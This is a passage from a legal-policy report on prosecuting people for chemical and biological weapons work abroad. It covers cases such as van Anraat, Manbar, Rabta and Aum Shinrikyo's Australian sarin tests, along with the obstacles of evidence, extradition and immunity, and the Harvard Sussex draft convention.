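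The 1540 Committee could base a new count on its matrices, perhaps as part of its next comprehensive review. Just adding up the entries would repeat the weakness of the 2012 count. The committee would get a more reliable answer by asking each government directly, as the OPCW does, and requesting the text of the law.

Until someone does this, the available figures allow only a wide estimate. The 44 states that Gibson and Shirazyan counted were about a quarter of those they examined. The share for chemical weapons, about two-thirds, is a plausible upper limit for biological weapons, because states are unlikely to have done more where they were asked to act than where they were legally required to.

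## Prosecutions for chemical and biological weapons work abroad

Most parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention now have laws that cover their citizens' work abroad, but none of the best-known prosecutions for such work relied on one. Dutch prosecutors charged a trader with complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq. Israel convicted a businessman of aiding an enemy, and West Germany convicted the head of a firm that built a Libyan poison gas plant of export offences and tax evasion. All this work predated the convention's entry into force in 1997, so prosecutors had to charge other crimes under their existing laws.

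| Case | Work, and where | Law used | Outcome | Role of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frans van Anraat, Dutch | Sold a mustard gas ingredient to Iraq, 1984–88 | War crimes | 16 years and 6 months | Not needed for jurisdiction; helped bring him home |
| Nahum Manbar, Israeli | Sold Iran materials and know-how in the early 1990s | Aiding an enemy | 16 years | Made the crime graver; perhaps not needed for jurisdiction |
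| Managers of Imhausen-Chemie, West German | Built a plant at Rabta, Libya, in the 1980s | Export and tax law | Up to 5 years | None |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japanese | Tested sarin in Australia, 1993 | Air safety rules | Two fines | None |
| Wouter Basson, South African | Allegedly conspired to kill people abroad in the 1980s | Conspiracy to murder | Charges quashed, wrongly | Secondary to the link with South African territory |
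| Three Belgian companies | Shipped a sarin ingredient to Syria, 2014–16 | Export law | Fines | None |
| Suspects in Spain | Allegedly shipped chemicals to Russia | Export law | Arrests in 2024 and 2025 | None |

### Convictions under the implementing laws

Most of the known convictions under laws implementing the two weapons conventions concern people who acted at home. In 2010 an English court jailed Ian Davison, a white supremacist, under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced a Tunisian man to ten years in prison under the biological weapons offence in Germany's War Weapons Control Act for making ricin in a flat in Cologne. American prosecutors used section 229 against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's car and mailbox in Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014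 because it did not think Congress had meant a chemical weapons law to cover an ordinary local assault.

One American case did involve a weapon made abroad. In 2020 Pascale Ferrier made ricin at home in Quebec and posted it to President Trump and to law enforcement officers in Texas. She pleaded guilty under section 175, the biological weapons law, and in 2023 was sentenced to almost 22 years in prison. But Ferrier was a citizen of France and Canada, not the United States, and her letters had arrived on American soil, so the case did not rely on the section's clause on American nationals abroad.

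If any court has convicted a national under an implementing law for weapons work abroad, the case has attracted very little notice. There may still have been convictions. No international body seems to publish a list of such judgments, and many countries do not publish lower-court decisions, so a guilty plea in a provincial court could easily go unnoticed abroad.

The official surveys do not settle the matter either. In its 2011 paper, the OPCW found no prosecution under an implementing law, but it looked only for cases of universal jurisdiction over the use of chemical weapons, so it would have missed a state that tried its own citizen for making them abroad. *A Prosecutor's Guide to Chemical and Biological Crimes*, published by the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), calls investigations and prosecutions in this field "infrequent" compared with other major complex crime.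 It says critical evidence was lost in some cases because investigators and prosecutors lacked experience.

The OPCW identified two trials in which national courts tried their own nationals over chemical attacks. In one, an Iraqi tribunal tried Saddam Hussein and other officials for the 1988 Anfal campaign against the Kurds. Those attacks took place inside Iraq, so the tribunal did not need to rely on the officials' nationality for jurisdiction. The other trial was of Frans van Anraat, who did business across several borders.

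### Frans van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Van Anraat was a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical it could turn into mustard gas in one step. Between 1984 and 1988 he bought more than 1,100 tonnes in the United States and Japan and supplied it through companies in several countries (European Court of Human Rights, *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, 2010). Prosecutors said he used one of them, a Panamanian company based in Switzerland, to hide the trade (Taipei Times, 2005). Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands.

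He avoided trial for more than 15 years. Italian authorities detained him in Milan in 1989 at the request of the United States but released him two months later, according to the Mail & Guardian's *'Dutch Chemical Ali' on trial for genocide* (2005). He then lived in Baghdad under another name for 14 years, and the United States dropped its arrest warrant in 2000 without telling the Dutch why. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he took a taxi to the Syrian border and returned to the Netherlands. Dutch police arrested him in Amsterdam in December 2004, when telephone intercepts suggested he was about to leave.

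Prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide against the Kurds or, if that failed, complicity in war crimes against them. They also charged him separately with complicity in war crimes for the gas attacks on Iran.

The District Court of The Hague acquitted van Anraat of the genocide charge. It found that Iraq's campaign against the Kurds was genocidal, but not that he knew this when he delivered the chemicals, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The Court of Appeal also rejected the charge. Under Dutch law, it can be enough that an accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the crime, but the judges did not think the evidence met even that lower standard.

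On the war crimes charge, van Anraat said he had not known what Iraq wanted the chemicals for. Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) explains that thiodiglycol has civilian uses, but the Court of Appeal held that Iraq could not have needed so much of it for those uses. The court concluded that from 1986 at the latest he knew Iraq was making mustard gas and would use it in the war. It did not matter that he had acted for money and not out of sympathy with the regime.

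The court also had to connect his chemicals with the attacks. According to the International Crimes Database, Dutch law requires only that an accomplice's help made the crime easier, not that it was indispensable. The prosecution could show much more than that, because Van Anraat had supplied at least 38 per cent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, and Iraq depended on him completely from 1985.

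His sentence changed at each court:

| Court | Date | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| District Court of The Hague | December 2005 | 15 years |
| Court of Appeal of The Hague | May 2007 | 17 years |
| Supreme Court of the Netherlands | June 2009 | 16 years and 6 months |

Dutch law allowed at most 15 years for one act of complicity in a crime that carried a life sentence. The Court of Appeal could go higher because van Anraat had committed the offence several times, and it imposed 17 years although the prosecution had asked for 15. The Supreme Court took off six months because its own proceedings had taken unreasonably long, according to the court's press report in NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that Dutch courts lacked jurisdiction and that the offence was too vague.

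The Dutch War Crimes Act had one clause covering anyone who committed a war crime abroad and another covering Dutch nationals. Although the defendant was Dutch, the Supreme Court relied on the first clause, which it described as conferring universal jurisdiction. The OPCW's paper instead says that because he was Dutch, the courts did not assert universal jurisdiction. The Supreme Court's own account is the better authority, although the judges could probably have reached the same result through the clause on nationals.

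Van Anraat's nationality mattered more in getting him into a Dutch courtroom. He had no valid passport when he fled Iraq, and Dutch officials gave him a travel document so that he could go home. Once he was there, the police could arrest him without another government's help.

His return also showed that a home government may be divided over whether to prosecute. His house in Amsterdam was an interior ministry safe house, and there were claims that he had given Dutch intelligence information about Iraq's weapons programmes in exchange for immunity. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of parliament, said that the justice ministry wanted to prosecute him while the interior ministry and the intelligence service wanted to protect him.

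### Why prosecutors charged war crimes

Prosecutors had few other charges available. Van Anraat made his last deliveries nine years before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and a court could not apply a later law to them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using poison gas in war, but not making it or trading in its ingredients.

Prosecutors could do little more with export law. The Netherlands did not require a licence to export thiodiglycol until the start of 1985. Van Anraat's supplies came from the United States and Japan, so some or all of them may never have passed through a Dutch port. Another Dutch firm, Melchemie, sold Iraq 1,000 tonnes of thionyl chloride and at least seven other chemicals. Only one of the chemicals required an export licence, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade.

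Even if van Anraat had broken an export rule in the 1980s, the offence would probably have been too old to prosecute by 2004 and would have carried a much shorter sentence. Heikelina Verrijn-Stuart, a Dutch specialist in international law, told reporters that authorities would previously have treated such sales as an economic crime.

But if Iraq had stored its mustard gas and never used it, van Anraat could have made the same deliveries, with the same knowledge, without committing an offence under the War Crimes Act, because there would have been no war crime to charge him with. Prosecutors also had to persuade the judges that thiodiglycol he had sold ended up in the munitions Iraq used in particular attacks in 1987 and 1988.

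A law that fully implements the Chemical Weapons Convention removes both difficulties. It bans helping anyone to make chemical weapons, so prosecutors could charge someone like van Anraat today after the first shipment, before anyone had died, though they would still have to prove what he knew.

### Nahum Manbar and Iran

Nahum Manbar sold Iran materials and know-how for making mustard and nerve gas while living outside Israel. He left Israel in 1980 after allegations of fraud and moved to France in 1985, according to the Iran Times, and he made $16 million from the sales between 1991 and 1994. Globes' *Manbar, Convicted of Aiding Iran to Make Chemical Weapons, Gets 16 Yrs* reports that he supplied 150 tonnes of a chemical that he knew could become a weapon, along with a list of equipment for a plant. JTA, a Jewish news agency, later reported from court records that he had signed an agreement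 to provide the knowledge to build the factories.

In June 1998 the Tel Aviv District Court convicted Manbar of aiding an enemy in its war against Israel, attempting to do so, and giving the enemy information with intent to harm the state's security. Prosecutors wanted a life sentence, which would have meant about twenty years in practice. The judges gave him sixteen, partly because of facts they heard in secret. They also criticised the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for saying before the sentence that he hoped Manbar would be punished severely.

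Manbar appealed, arguing that Israeli security officials had known about his business and that it had not endangered the state. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal, JTA reported.

The judges dwelt on his nationality, asking how an Israeli citizen who was born on a kibbutz and had been a paratroop officer could have sold such things to an enemy. But Israel may not have needed to rely on his citizenship to try him, because the protective principle lets a state punish even foreigners who threaten its security.

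A charge of aiding the enemy depends on who the customer is. If Manbar had sold the same chemicals to a government on good terms with Israel, the charge would have failed, however many people the gas might kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not distinguish between customers in this way, but it did not oblige Israel to pass a wider law because Israel has signed but never ratified it.

### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

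In 1984 the West German company Imhausen-Chemie accepted a $150 million contract to build a plant in Libya, supposedly for medicines and insecticides. Time's *West Germany the Wages of Death* reports that the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, admitted in court that he had soon realised the plant was for making nerve gas. He went ahead anyway, set up a dummy company in Hong Kong and made $12 million in profit.

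A West German who supplied Libya with a plant suitable for making poison gas pleaded guilty in June 1990 and received five years in prison. The judge in Mannheim told him that he had delivered the plant knowingly, but prosecutors could not charge him with that. They could charge him only with violating export rules and evading taxes, which Time blamed on "glaring weaknesses in West German law". JTA's *West German Admits He Helped Libya with Plant* reports that he admitted failing to pay tax on $16 million of profits from his Libyan deals.

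His subordinates received much lighter sentences. In 1991 the court sentenced Eugen Lang, the firm's chief chemist, to 16 months and a fine of more than $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. An engineer who helped design the plant received 14 months, and another designer received a suspended sentence. JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* reports that Lang had brought a cheque for 225,000 marks to court and described it as his bonus from the project. Prosecutors had twelve more cases pending.

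The export charges depended on goods leaving West Germany without the required permission. They worked against a company that had shipped equipment, but they would have been of little use against a German engineer who flew to Rabta and ran the production line without shipping anything. Libya would not have prosecuted the engineer either, because the plant was its own government's project.

The affair also embarrassed the government. Hippenstiel-Imhausen testified that Salzgitter, a largely state-owned company, had been deeply involved in the shipments as a subcontractor, and the West German parliament planned to examine its role.

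In November 1990, Germany amended its War Weapons Control Act, formally the *Ausführungsgesetz zu Artikel 26 Abs. 2 des Grundgesetzes* (1961), to make it a crime to develop, make or trade in chemical or biological weapons, or to help someone else do so. Parliament extended the ban to Germans abroad. The government published the revised text of the whole act later that month. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until more than two years later, so the scandal had led Germany to cover its nationals abroad before any treaty required it.

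Under the new law, prosecutors could have charged both Hippenstiel-Imhausen and the engineer on the production line with helping Libya to make chemical weapons. But the law could not apply to work already done, so Lang and his colleagues still faced export charges in 1991, even though the new offence was by then in force.

The act's parallel ban on nuclear weapons work has since led to a conviction. In 2008 a court in Stuttgart sentenced Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who lived in Switzerland, to five and a half years for helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. The clause on Germans abroad also covers the nuclear ban, although Lerch's dealings may have had enough connection with German territory to be prosecuted without it.

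### Aum Shinrikyo's sheep station

In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that later attacked the Tokyo subway, bought Banjawarn, a remote sheep station in Western Australia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, flew to Perth that September with about two dozen followers and a large amount of excess baggage. Customs officers found chemicals in the baggage, including hydrochloric acid in containers labelled hand soap. A Perth court fined two members, Seiichi Endo and Tomomasa Nakagawa, for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft.

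Both men were central to the sect's weapons programme. The group went on to Banjawarn and appears to have tested sarin on sheep there. Australian police learned of this only after the subway attack in March 1995, when they searched Banjawarn, which the sect had sold the year before, and found sheep carcasses and chemical traces that pointed to sarin.

Australia needed no special jurisdiction over the visitors, since they had acted on its territory, but it had no suitable crime to charge them with. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act in 1994, after the tests, so the act could not apply to them. The suspects had also returned to Japan by the time the police had evidence.

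Japan could prosecute its nationals for only certain crimes committed abroad, which included murder but not killing sheep. It had no specific ban on making sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack. Nobody seems to have been charged in Japan or Australia over the sarin at Banjawarn.

This made little difference to the two men's punishment. Japanese courts convicted Endo and Nakagawa of murder over the sect's attacks in Japan and sentenced them to death, and Japan executed them in 2018. But if Australian police had discovered the tests in late 1993, and Japan had already had a law like the one it has now, Japanese prosecutors could have charged the sect's chemists over the Australian work more than a year before the subway attack.

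Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biochemistry in California, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax for al-Qaeda in a laboratory near Kandahar, Afghanistan, according to the American commission on the September 11 attacks. Malaysia arrested him when he came home that December and held him for about seven years without trial, under a security law that allowed detention on the government's order. The detention kept him out of a laboratory, but no court tested the evidence about the anthrax.

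### Wouter Basson and the plots to kill abroad

Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological weapons programme of South Africa's apartheid government. His trial began in Pretoria in October 1999. Prosecutors accused him of supplying poisons for use against the government's opponents, and of fraud and drug offences.

Six of the charges alleged conspiracies to murder people outside South Africa, in countries including Namibia, Mozambique and Britain. The largest involved about 200 prisoners from SWAPO, the movement fighting for Namibia's independence. Prosecutors alleged that soldiers had killed them with overdoses of muscle relaxants and thrown their bodies into the sea from aircraft.

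The prosecution based these charges on the Riotous Assemblies Act of 1956, which makes it a crime to conspire to commit "any offence". Basson's lawyers argued that a murder in another country was not an offence that South African courts could try, so conspiring to commit one was not a crime under the act. The judge, Willie Hartzenberg, agreed and quashed all six charges before hearing any evidence on them. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of the remaining charges.

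In September 2005, the Constitutional Court held in *S v Basson* that South African courts could try the alleged conspiracies because they had a real and substantial connection with the country. According to the charges, the conspirators had made their plans in South Africa as part of its military operations. The court set aside the order quashing the charges and left prosecutors to decide whether to bring them again. They chose not to, because they believed a second trial would violate the rule against trying someone twice for the same crime.

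Basson was therefore never tried on the six charges. The only finding against him came in December 2013, when the body that regulates South African doctors found him guilty of unprofessional conduct over his work for Project Coast.

The Constitutional Court relied mainly on the plotters' connection with South African territory, so its reasoning might not cover a South African who joined a poison programme that foreigners had planned and run abroad. A clause that clearly applied to nationals' conduct abroad would cover that person, and would have made it harder for Hartzenberg to quash the charges. South Africa had no such clause for chemical or biological weapons when the killings allegedly took place in the 1980s.

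### Charges over exports from home

Prosecutors have found it easier to prosecute people who supply weapons programmes from their own country. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies that had exported 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the necessary licences. Isopropanol is a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. The court fined the companies and gave two managers suspended prison sentences.

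The goods had left from Belgian territory, so the authorities did not need Belgium's claim to universal jurisdiction over chemical weapons crimes. In the customs case, they did not have to prove that anyone had meant to make sarin, and a court can convict a company of an export offence as easily as it can a person.

Spanish police made arrests in October 2024 and February 2025 over an alleged network sending chemicals to Russia, according to *Trust & Verify* (2025), the bulletin of VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation. Spain's interior ministry said one of the chemicals was a recognised precursor of chemical weapons. A Spanish company had allegedly routed the shipments through countries outside the European Union to hide their destination. At least nine Spanish agencies took part in the operation, and the investigation was still under way in July 2025.

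An export charge treats a potential weapons crime as a breach of trade rules, so the penalties tend to be lighter. The Belgian managers, for example, did not go to prison. Export law is also least effective against someone like van Anraat, who can buy a chemical in one foreign country and deliver it to another. The European Union now controls such brokering too, but mainly when the broker lives or is established in the EU. A European chemist who emigrates and advises a foreign weapons programme in person may not export or broker anything, and prosecutors would then need the implementing law.

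### What the lack of cases can show

The lack of known convictions under the implementing laws does not show whether those laws deter almost everyone or have no effect. A chemist who turns down a job at a foreign weapons laboratory for fear of prison leaves no court record, and neither does one who takes the job and is never caught.

Timing partly explains the lack of reported prosecutions. The van Anraat, Manbar, Imhausen-Chemie, Aum Shinrikyo and Basson cases all concern conduct in the 1980s and early 1990s, when few countries banned their nationals from doing such work abroad. Most of the laws are too recent to have applied to the best-documented programmes, such as Iraq's and Libya's in the 1980s.

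Opportunities may also have become rarer, since nearly every state has now renounced chemical weapons and a scientist has fewer foreign programmes to join. That would be a success of the convention as a whole rather than of its clause on nationals in particular. The Belgian and Spanish cases suggest that some foreign demand for the ingredients has continued, but they do not show whether people from countries with strong laws are any less willing to do the work itself.

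Some weapons work abroad also goes unrecorded because prosecutors charge another offence that is easier to prove. If a suspect has shipped chemicals without a licence and also advised a foreign laboratory, the shipping documents may prove the export offence, while the advice would take years to investigate. A prosecutor can sensibly bring only the export charge, but the court record will then not mention the weapons work.

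In several of the known cases, the evidence emerged for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. The Dutch prosecutor relied on American, UN and Iraqi information about van Anraat. The United States publicly accused Libya of building a poison gas plant at Rabta before West Germany charged anyone, and Australian police searched Banjawarn only after people had died in Tokyo. With a better jurisdiction clause, prosecutors would have had a more suitable charge in each case, but they would not have learned of the work any sooner.

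Counting convictions will probably never show how well these laws deter people, because there are too few convictions to compare countries that have the laws with countries that don't. The OPCW already asks governments about their laws every year, and it could get better information by also asking how many investigations they have opened into their nationals' work abroad and why each one closed. Even an investigation that ended without charges would show that the police had used the law.

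## What stands between a law and a trial

Suppose a country has a complete law against chemical weapons, and one of its citizens, a chemist, is making nerve agents in a laboratory abroad. Before a court can convict the chemist, the country has to learn of the work, obtain evidence from a place where its police have no powers, get the chemist into a courtroom and find a prosecutor willing to bring the case. The treaties help little with this. The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty of legal assistance is vague, and neither it nor the Biological Weapons Convention mentions extradition. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* points out that Resolution 1540 covers neither extradition nor legal assistance.

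### Learning of the work

A government's police, customs officers and factory inspectors might notice a nerve agent laboratory at home, but to detect one abroad it has to rely on its intelligence services, a tip from another government, or traces that the work leaves at home, such as a bank transfer or an order for equipment. A chemist who takes a job abroad, is paid there and buys supplies locally may leave no such traces.

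OPCW inspectors are unlikely to find the laboratory either. They mostly visit sites that governments have declared, and a secret laboratory would not be among them. A party can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory, but no party seems ever to have done so. Inspectors check whether governments comply with the treaty, and the OPCW cannot charge individuals.

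The biological treaty has no inspectors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its working group in December 2026 that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The protocol that collapsed in 2001 might have changed this. *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons under International Law* (Meselson, 1997) describes a draft with random visits to declared sites, visits to clear up ambiguities, and investigations of suspected violations. Some company representatives wanted only the investigations because they feared that routine visits would expose trade secrets. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that the treaty still needs declarations, visits and inspections, but do not expect them soon.

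A party that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in October 2022, against Ukraine and the United States. The parties had already held a formal consultation that September and reached no consensus on whether Russia's allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). The Council then rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. This procedure is designed for disputes between governments, so it is of little use to a prosecutor looking for an individual biologist.

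The best source of evidence may be a colleague of the suspect. *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998) records a meeting of lawyers and weapons experts in Cambridge. One participant worried that threatening every technician with prosecution would discourage defectors, and suggested an amnesty for those who testified. But one country's amnesty does not normally bind another, so an informant might still face charges elsewhere.

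### Collecting evidence abroad

Once the home country suspects the chemist, it can ask the host country for mutual legal assistance, which is formal help between states in gathering evidence and serving documents for criminal cases. The home country's prosecutor describes the suspected crime and the evidence needed, and the government passes the request to its counterpart. The host country's own police or courts then do the work under their own law. In its 1998 note, the OPCW listed the help that a party might request:

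- identifying suspects and finding the addresses of people involved;
- taking testimony;
- producing or preserving documents and other evidence;
- carrying out searches and seizures;
- serving and authenticating documents;
- transferring the proceedings to another country;
- extraditing the suspect.

A case against the chemist could need most of these. To show the purpose of the work, prosecutors would want colleagues' testimony and the customer's letters as well as laboratory samples.

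Countries usually help with each other's criminal investigations under treaties, many of them between two states. Without a treaty, according to the OPCW, they help case by case through diplomatic channels, which may be too slow for a criminal investigation and cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. A UN convention of 2000 against organised crime has since filled part of this gap, but it is meant for groups that commit serious crimes for profit, so it would not normally cover a chemist working alone.

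The OPCW also found that legal assistance between countries was less developed for administrative cases than for criminal ones. A party that punishes companies with administrative fines instead of convictions may therefore find it harder to get evidence from abroad.

If the host government sponsors the laboratory, the request goes to the chemist's employer, which could comply only by searching its own building and handing over proof that it had broken its promises. Assistance treaties commonly let a state refuse requests that would harm its security, and a government that denies having a weapons programme can reply that it found nothing. The request would also warn the chemist. Meselson pointed out more broadly in 1997 that domestic law does nothing to deter or punish weapons work that the state orders or tolerates.

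A host government that had no part in the work may still be unable to help. Where dual criminality applies, a local judge can order a search or compel a witness only if the chemist's suspected conduct would also be a crime under local law. In a country with no ban on chemical weapons, that conduct may be legal unless it breaks another law, such as one on explosives or hazardous waste.

The OPCW noted that Switzerland's chemical weapons law, and to a limited extent Britain's, expressly authorized cooperation with foreign courts. The Swiss clause helps foreign prosecutors get evidence from Switzerland, but it does not help Swiss prosecutors get evidence from countries that have no similar clause.

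Prosecutors can sometimes build a case from evidence held elsewhere, such as a supplier's invoices in a third country. Intelligence is harder to use because an agency may refuse to reveal its source in open court, and Britain generally bars prosecutors from using its own telephone intercepts as evidence.

### Getting the chemist to court

If the chemist stays abroad, the home country has to request extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect for trial. The OPCW's note sets out what a state would check before agreeing:

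- whether the act is a crime in both countries;
- whether the request is a pretext for punishing someone for their race, religion, nationality or politics;
- whether a court has already tried the suspect for it;
- whether an amnesty, an immunity or a time limit now protects the suspect;
- whether the requesting state will try the suspect only for the offence named in the request.

The first condition generally applies to the law at the time of the act. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw out most of the torture charges in Spain's request to extradite Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, because torture committed abroad had not been a crime in British law until 1988. A host country that bans nerve agents only after discovering the laboratory may therefore be unable to extradite the chemist for the earlier work. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* warns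 that an offence may also not be serious enough for extradition if it carries less than a year in prison.

Nationality jurisdiction in particular faces another obstacle. According to the *Commentary*, many extradition treaties cover only crimes committed on the requesting state's territory. Under such a treaty, the chemist's home country would have no right to request extradition for work done abroad, even if its own law made that work a crime.

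States have no general duty to extradite anyone, and many refuse to extradite their own nationals. Brazil's constitution bars the extradition of citizens by birth, and Germany's allows the surrender of Germans only to other European Union countries and international courts. States usually justify such rules by saying that they owe their citizens protection, and that a foreign court may treat them unfairly or try them in a language they don't understand. Britain and the United States do extradite their nationals, partly because common-law countries have traditionally left crimes to be tried where they happened.

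Suppose the chemist is German and flies home before the host country makes an arrest. If the host country is outside the European Union, Germany will not send the chemist back, even if the host has a strict law and all the evidence. Unless the chemist travels again, only Germany can hold a trial, and only if its law covers what its nationals do abroad. The OPCW wrote that a state that refuses extradition "will be expected" to bring the suspect before its own courts, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require this.

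The rule can also work against the home country, because a chemist who holds both nationalities may be safe from extradition in the host country. A chemist who moves to a third country may be safe from trial there, since that country need not have a law allowing it to try foreigners for work done elsewhere.

Nobody can extradite a company. Participants in the Cambridge workshop suggested freezing its assets instead, which works only where it has some.

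### Working for a foreign government

If the chemist works for another government, that government may object that the home country's courts are judging its official acts. Functional immunity protects people from foreign courts for what they do on behalf of a state, even after they leave the job. It is unclear whether a hired scientist would count as an official for this purpose, or could claim the immunity in their own country's courts.

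The House of Lords refused Pinochet immunity for torture, but its reasoning is hard to apply to weapons work. The Torture Convention's definition of torture requires the involvement of a public official, so immunity for officials would have left hardly anyone to prosecute. A ban on making nerve agents could still be enforced against private individuals even if officials were immune.

The International Law Commission has tried to settle which crimes fall outside functional immunity. In May 2026 it adopted 17 draft articles on officials' immunity, which Fife introduced for the drafting committee in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2026). The most disputed article lists the exceptions, which in the 2022 version were genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. That list would cover someone who used nerve gas in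 a war, but not someone who only made it.

Even these exceptions remain contentious. The International Law Commission's members voted on the article in April 2026 (Oyarzábal, *Explanation of vote*, 2026), and *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes the dispute as continuing. According to the Commission's records, supporters cite recent decisions in which German courts denied functional immunity for crimes against humanity, but most of the recent practice comes from European states. The draft articles are not binding unless states turn them into a treaty or accept them as customary law.

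Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have a wider, personal immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2002 in a case between Congo and Belgium. A foreign court could not try a president who had ordered the nerve agents until that president left office.

### When two states want the case

The host country may want to try the chemist because the work happened there, and the home country may want to because the chemist is its citizen. According to the OPCW's note, so may the country holding the chemist and any country the crime harmed. No general rule determines which of these countries tries the case.

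Participants in the Cambridge workshop reported that negotiators had repeatedly tried and failed to write a rule for ranking competing requests into other treaties. Common-law countries tended to favour the country where the crime took place, and civil-law countries the suspect's country of nationality. One suggestion was to honour whichever request arrived first, but that would reward speed over evidence. The *Commentary* regards competing requests as extremely rare, and a lack of interested prosecutors seems the more likely problem.

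Where someone is tried first can determine whether another country may try them for the same act. Human rights law protects people from being tried twice within a single country, but states differ on whether a foreign verdict bars a new trial. Dutch law generally bars one after a foreign acquittal or a fully served foreign sentence, while American law allows it.

A host government could exploit this by bringing what workshop participants called a friendly prosecution, in which it does not press hard for a conviction or a long sentence. If the chemist's home country recognized the verdict, it could not then hold a proper trial. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes an exception for sham trials, but the weapons conventions do not. A decision not to prosecute does not normally prevent a trial elsewhere. If the chemist went back to work after the first trial, prosecutors could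 charge the later conduct.

### Deciding not to prosecute

The home country's prosecutors may decline to bring charges even when they have the chemist in custody and the evidence in hand. Often they have good reason, such as a doubtful witness or a supplier who may not have known what the customer wanted. But a government may also fear offending an ally that bought the weapons or exposing a state-owned firm that supplied the equipment. Or the suspect may have been an informant, as some people claimed of Frans van Anraat.

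No body under either weapons convention reviews decisions not to prosecute. The OPCW's Executive Council would struggle to object to such a decision because Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no clear duty to prosecute. Other governments may never learn that there was a case to bring. An outside reviewer would also find some decisions hard to judge, because a prosecutor who declines a case to protect an intelligence source usually can't explain why.

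### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

In 1996 the directors of the Harvard Sussex Program, Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and University of Sussex weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, began drafting a treaty to close some of these gaps. They refined the text with legal experts at Harvard in 1997 and in Cambridge in 1998. Their draft would make it an international crime for anyone to knowingly make, hold, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons, to order or help others to do so, or to threaten to use them.

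Its central provision is a prosecute-or-extradite duty. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". This wording comes from the hijacking convention and later treaties modelled on it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Harvard Sussex draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigner found on a party's territory after making weapons abroad | No duty to have jurisdiction | Duty to have jurisdiction if the party does not extradite |
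| Extradition | Not mentioned | All the offences become extraditable, including those committed abroad by the requesting state's nationals |
| Legal assistance | "The appropriate form" | "The greatest measure"; a party may not refuse just because the crime is political |
| Official position or superior orders | Not mentioned | No defence |
| Companies' work abroad | No duty | Covered where national law allows companies to be criminally liable |
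| Reports to other governments | National laws | National laws, and the outcome of each prosecution |

The accused could still argue that they reasonably believed the work was lawful. This would protect a technician who thought the laboratory made pesticides.

The draft's supporters disagree about how far it reaches. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, write that it would cover any suspect on a party's territory, whatever their nationality and wherever they committed the crime. The *Commentary* suggests that this would apply only to people who had used the weapons. The draft's text supports Meselson and Robinson, because its clause on suspects present in a party's territory refers to all the offences.

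A duty to submit a case for prosecution is weaker than a duty to prosecute. The authorities must treat the case like any other grave crime, so they may still drop it for lack of evidence. Some workshop participants thought this too weak, while others saw no practical alternative to trusting prosecutors' judgement. The duty can still have force. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had breached a similar clause in the Torture Convention by failing to submit the case of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him four years later. The Harvard Sussex draft would also let a party take such a dispute to the International Court of Justice if the two sides could not agree on how to arbitrate it.

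### The arguments and the outcome

The best argument for the draft is that suspects would have fewer places to hide. A chemist who had worked for a foreign programme could be arrested in any country that joined, even if the chemist's own government and the host government both did nothing. Parties would also have to adopt the same list of crimes, which would largely remove the problem of dual criminality between them. Meselson added that when a government breaks the ban, other states often have to choose between doing nothing and imposing sanctions that hurt innocent people. Prosecuting those responsible would give them another option.

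The workshop's participants raised mostly political objections. Countries without nuclear weapons might resent a treaty that let nuclear powers try their citizens for chemical weapons work while nuclear scientists faced no equivalent risk. Many developing countries were already tired of new treaties and suspicious of rules that Western states had devised, and some had only one official for all such weapons. Negotiating another treaty could also distract governments from the existing chemical and biological weapons conventions.

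An American Justice Department lawyer warned that terms such as "peaceful purposes" were so vague that one country could unfairly punish work that another considered innocent. One participant wanted to concentrate on company directors, while another thought that firms working for profit would particularly fear being branded international criminals.

Even under the draft, a country could have arrested the chemist at its airport and still been unable to prove what happened in the laboratory. A government running a secret programme would have little reason to join, and the *Commentary* adds that the duty of assistance would not oblige parties to share sensitive information.

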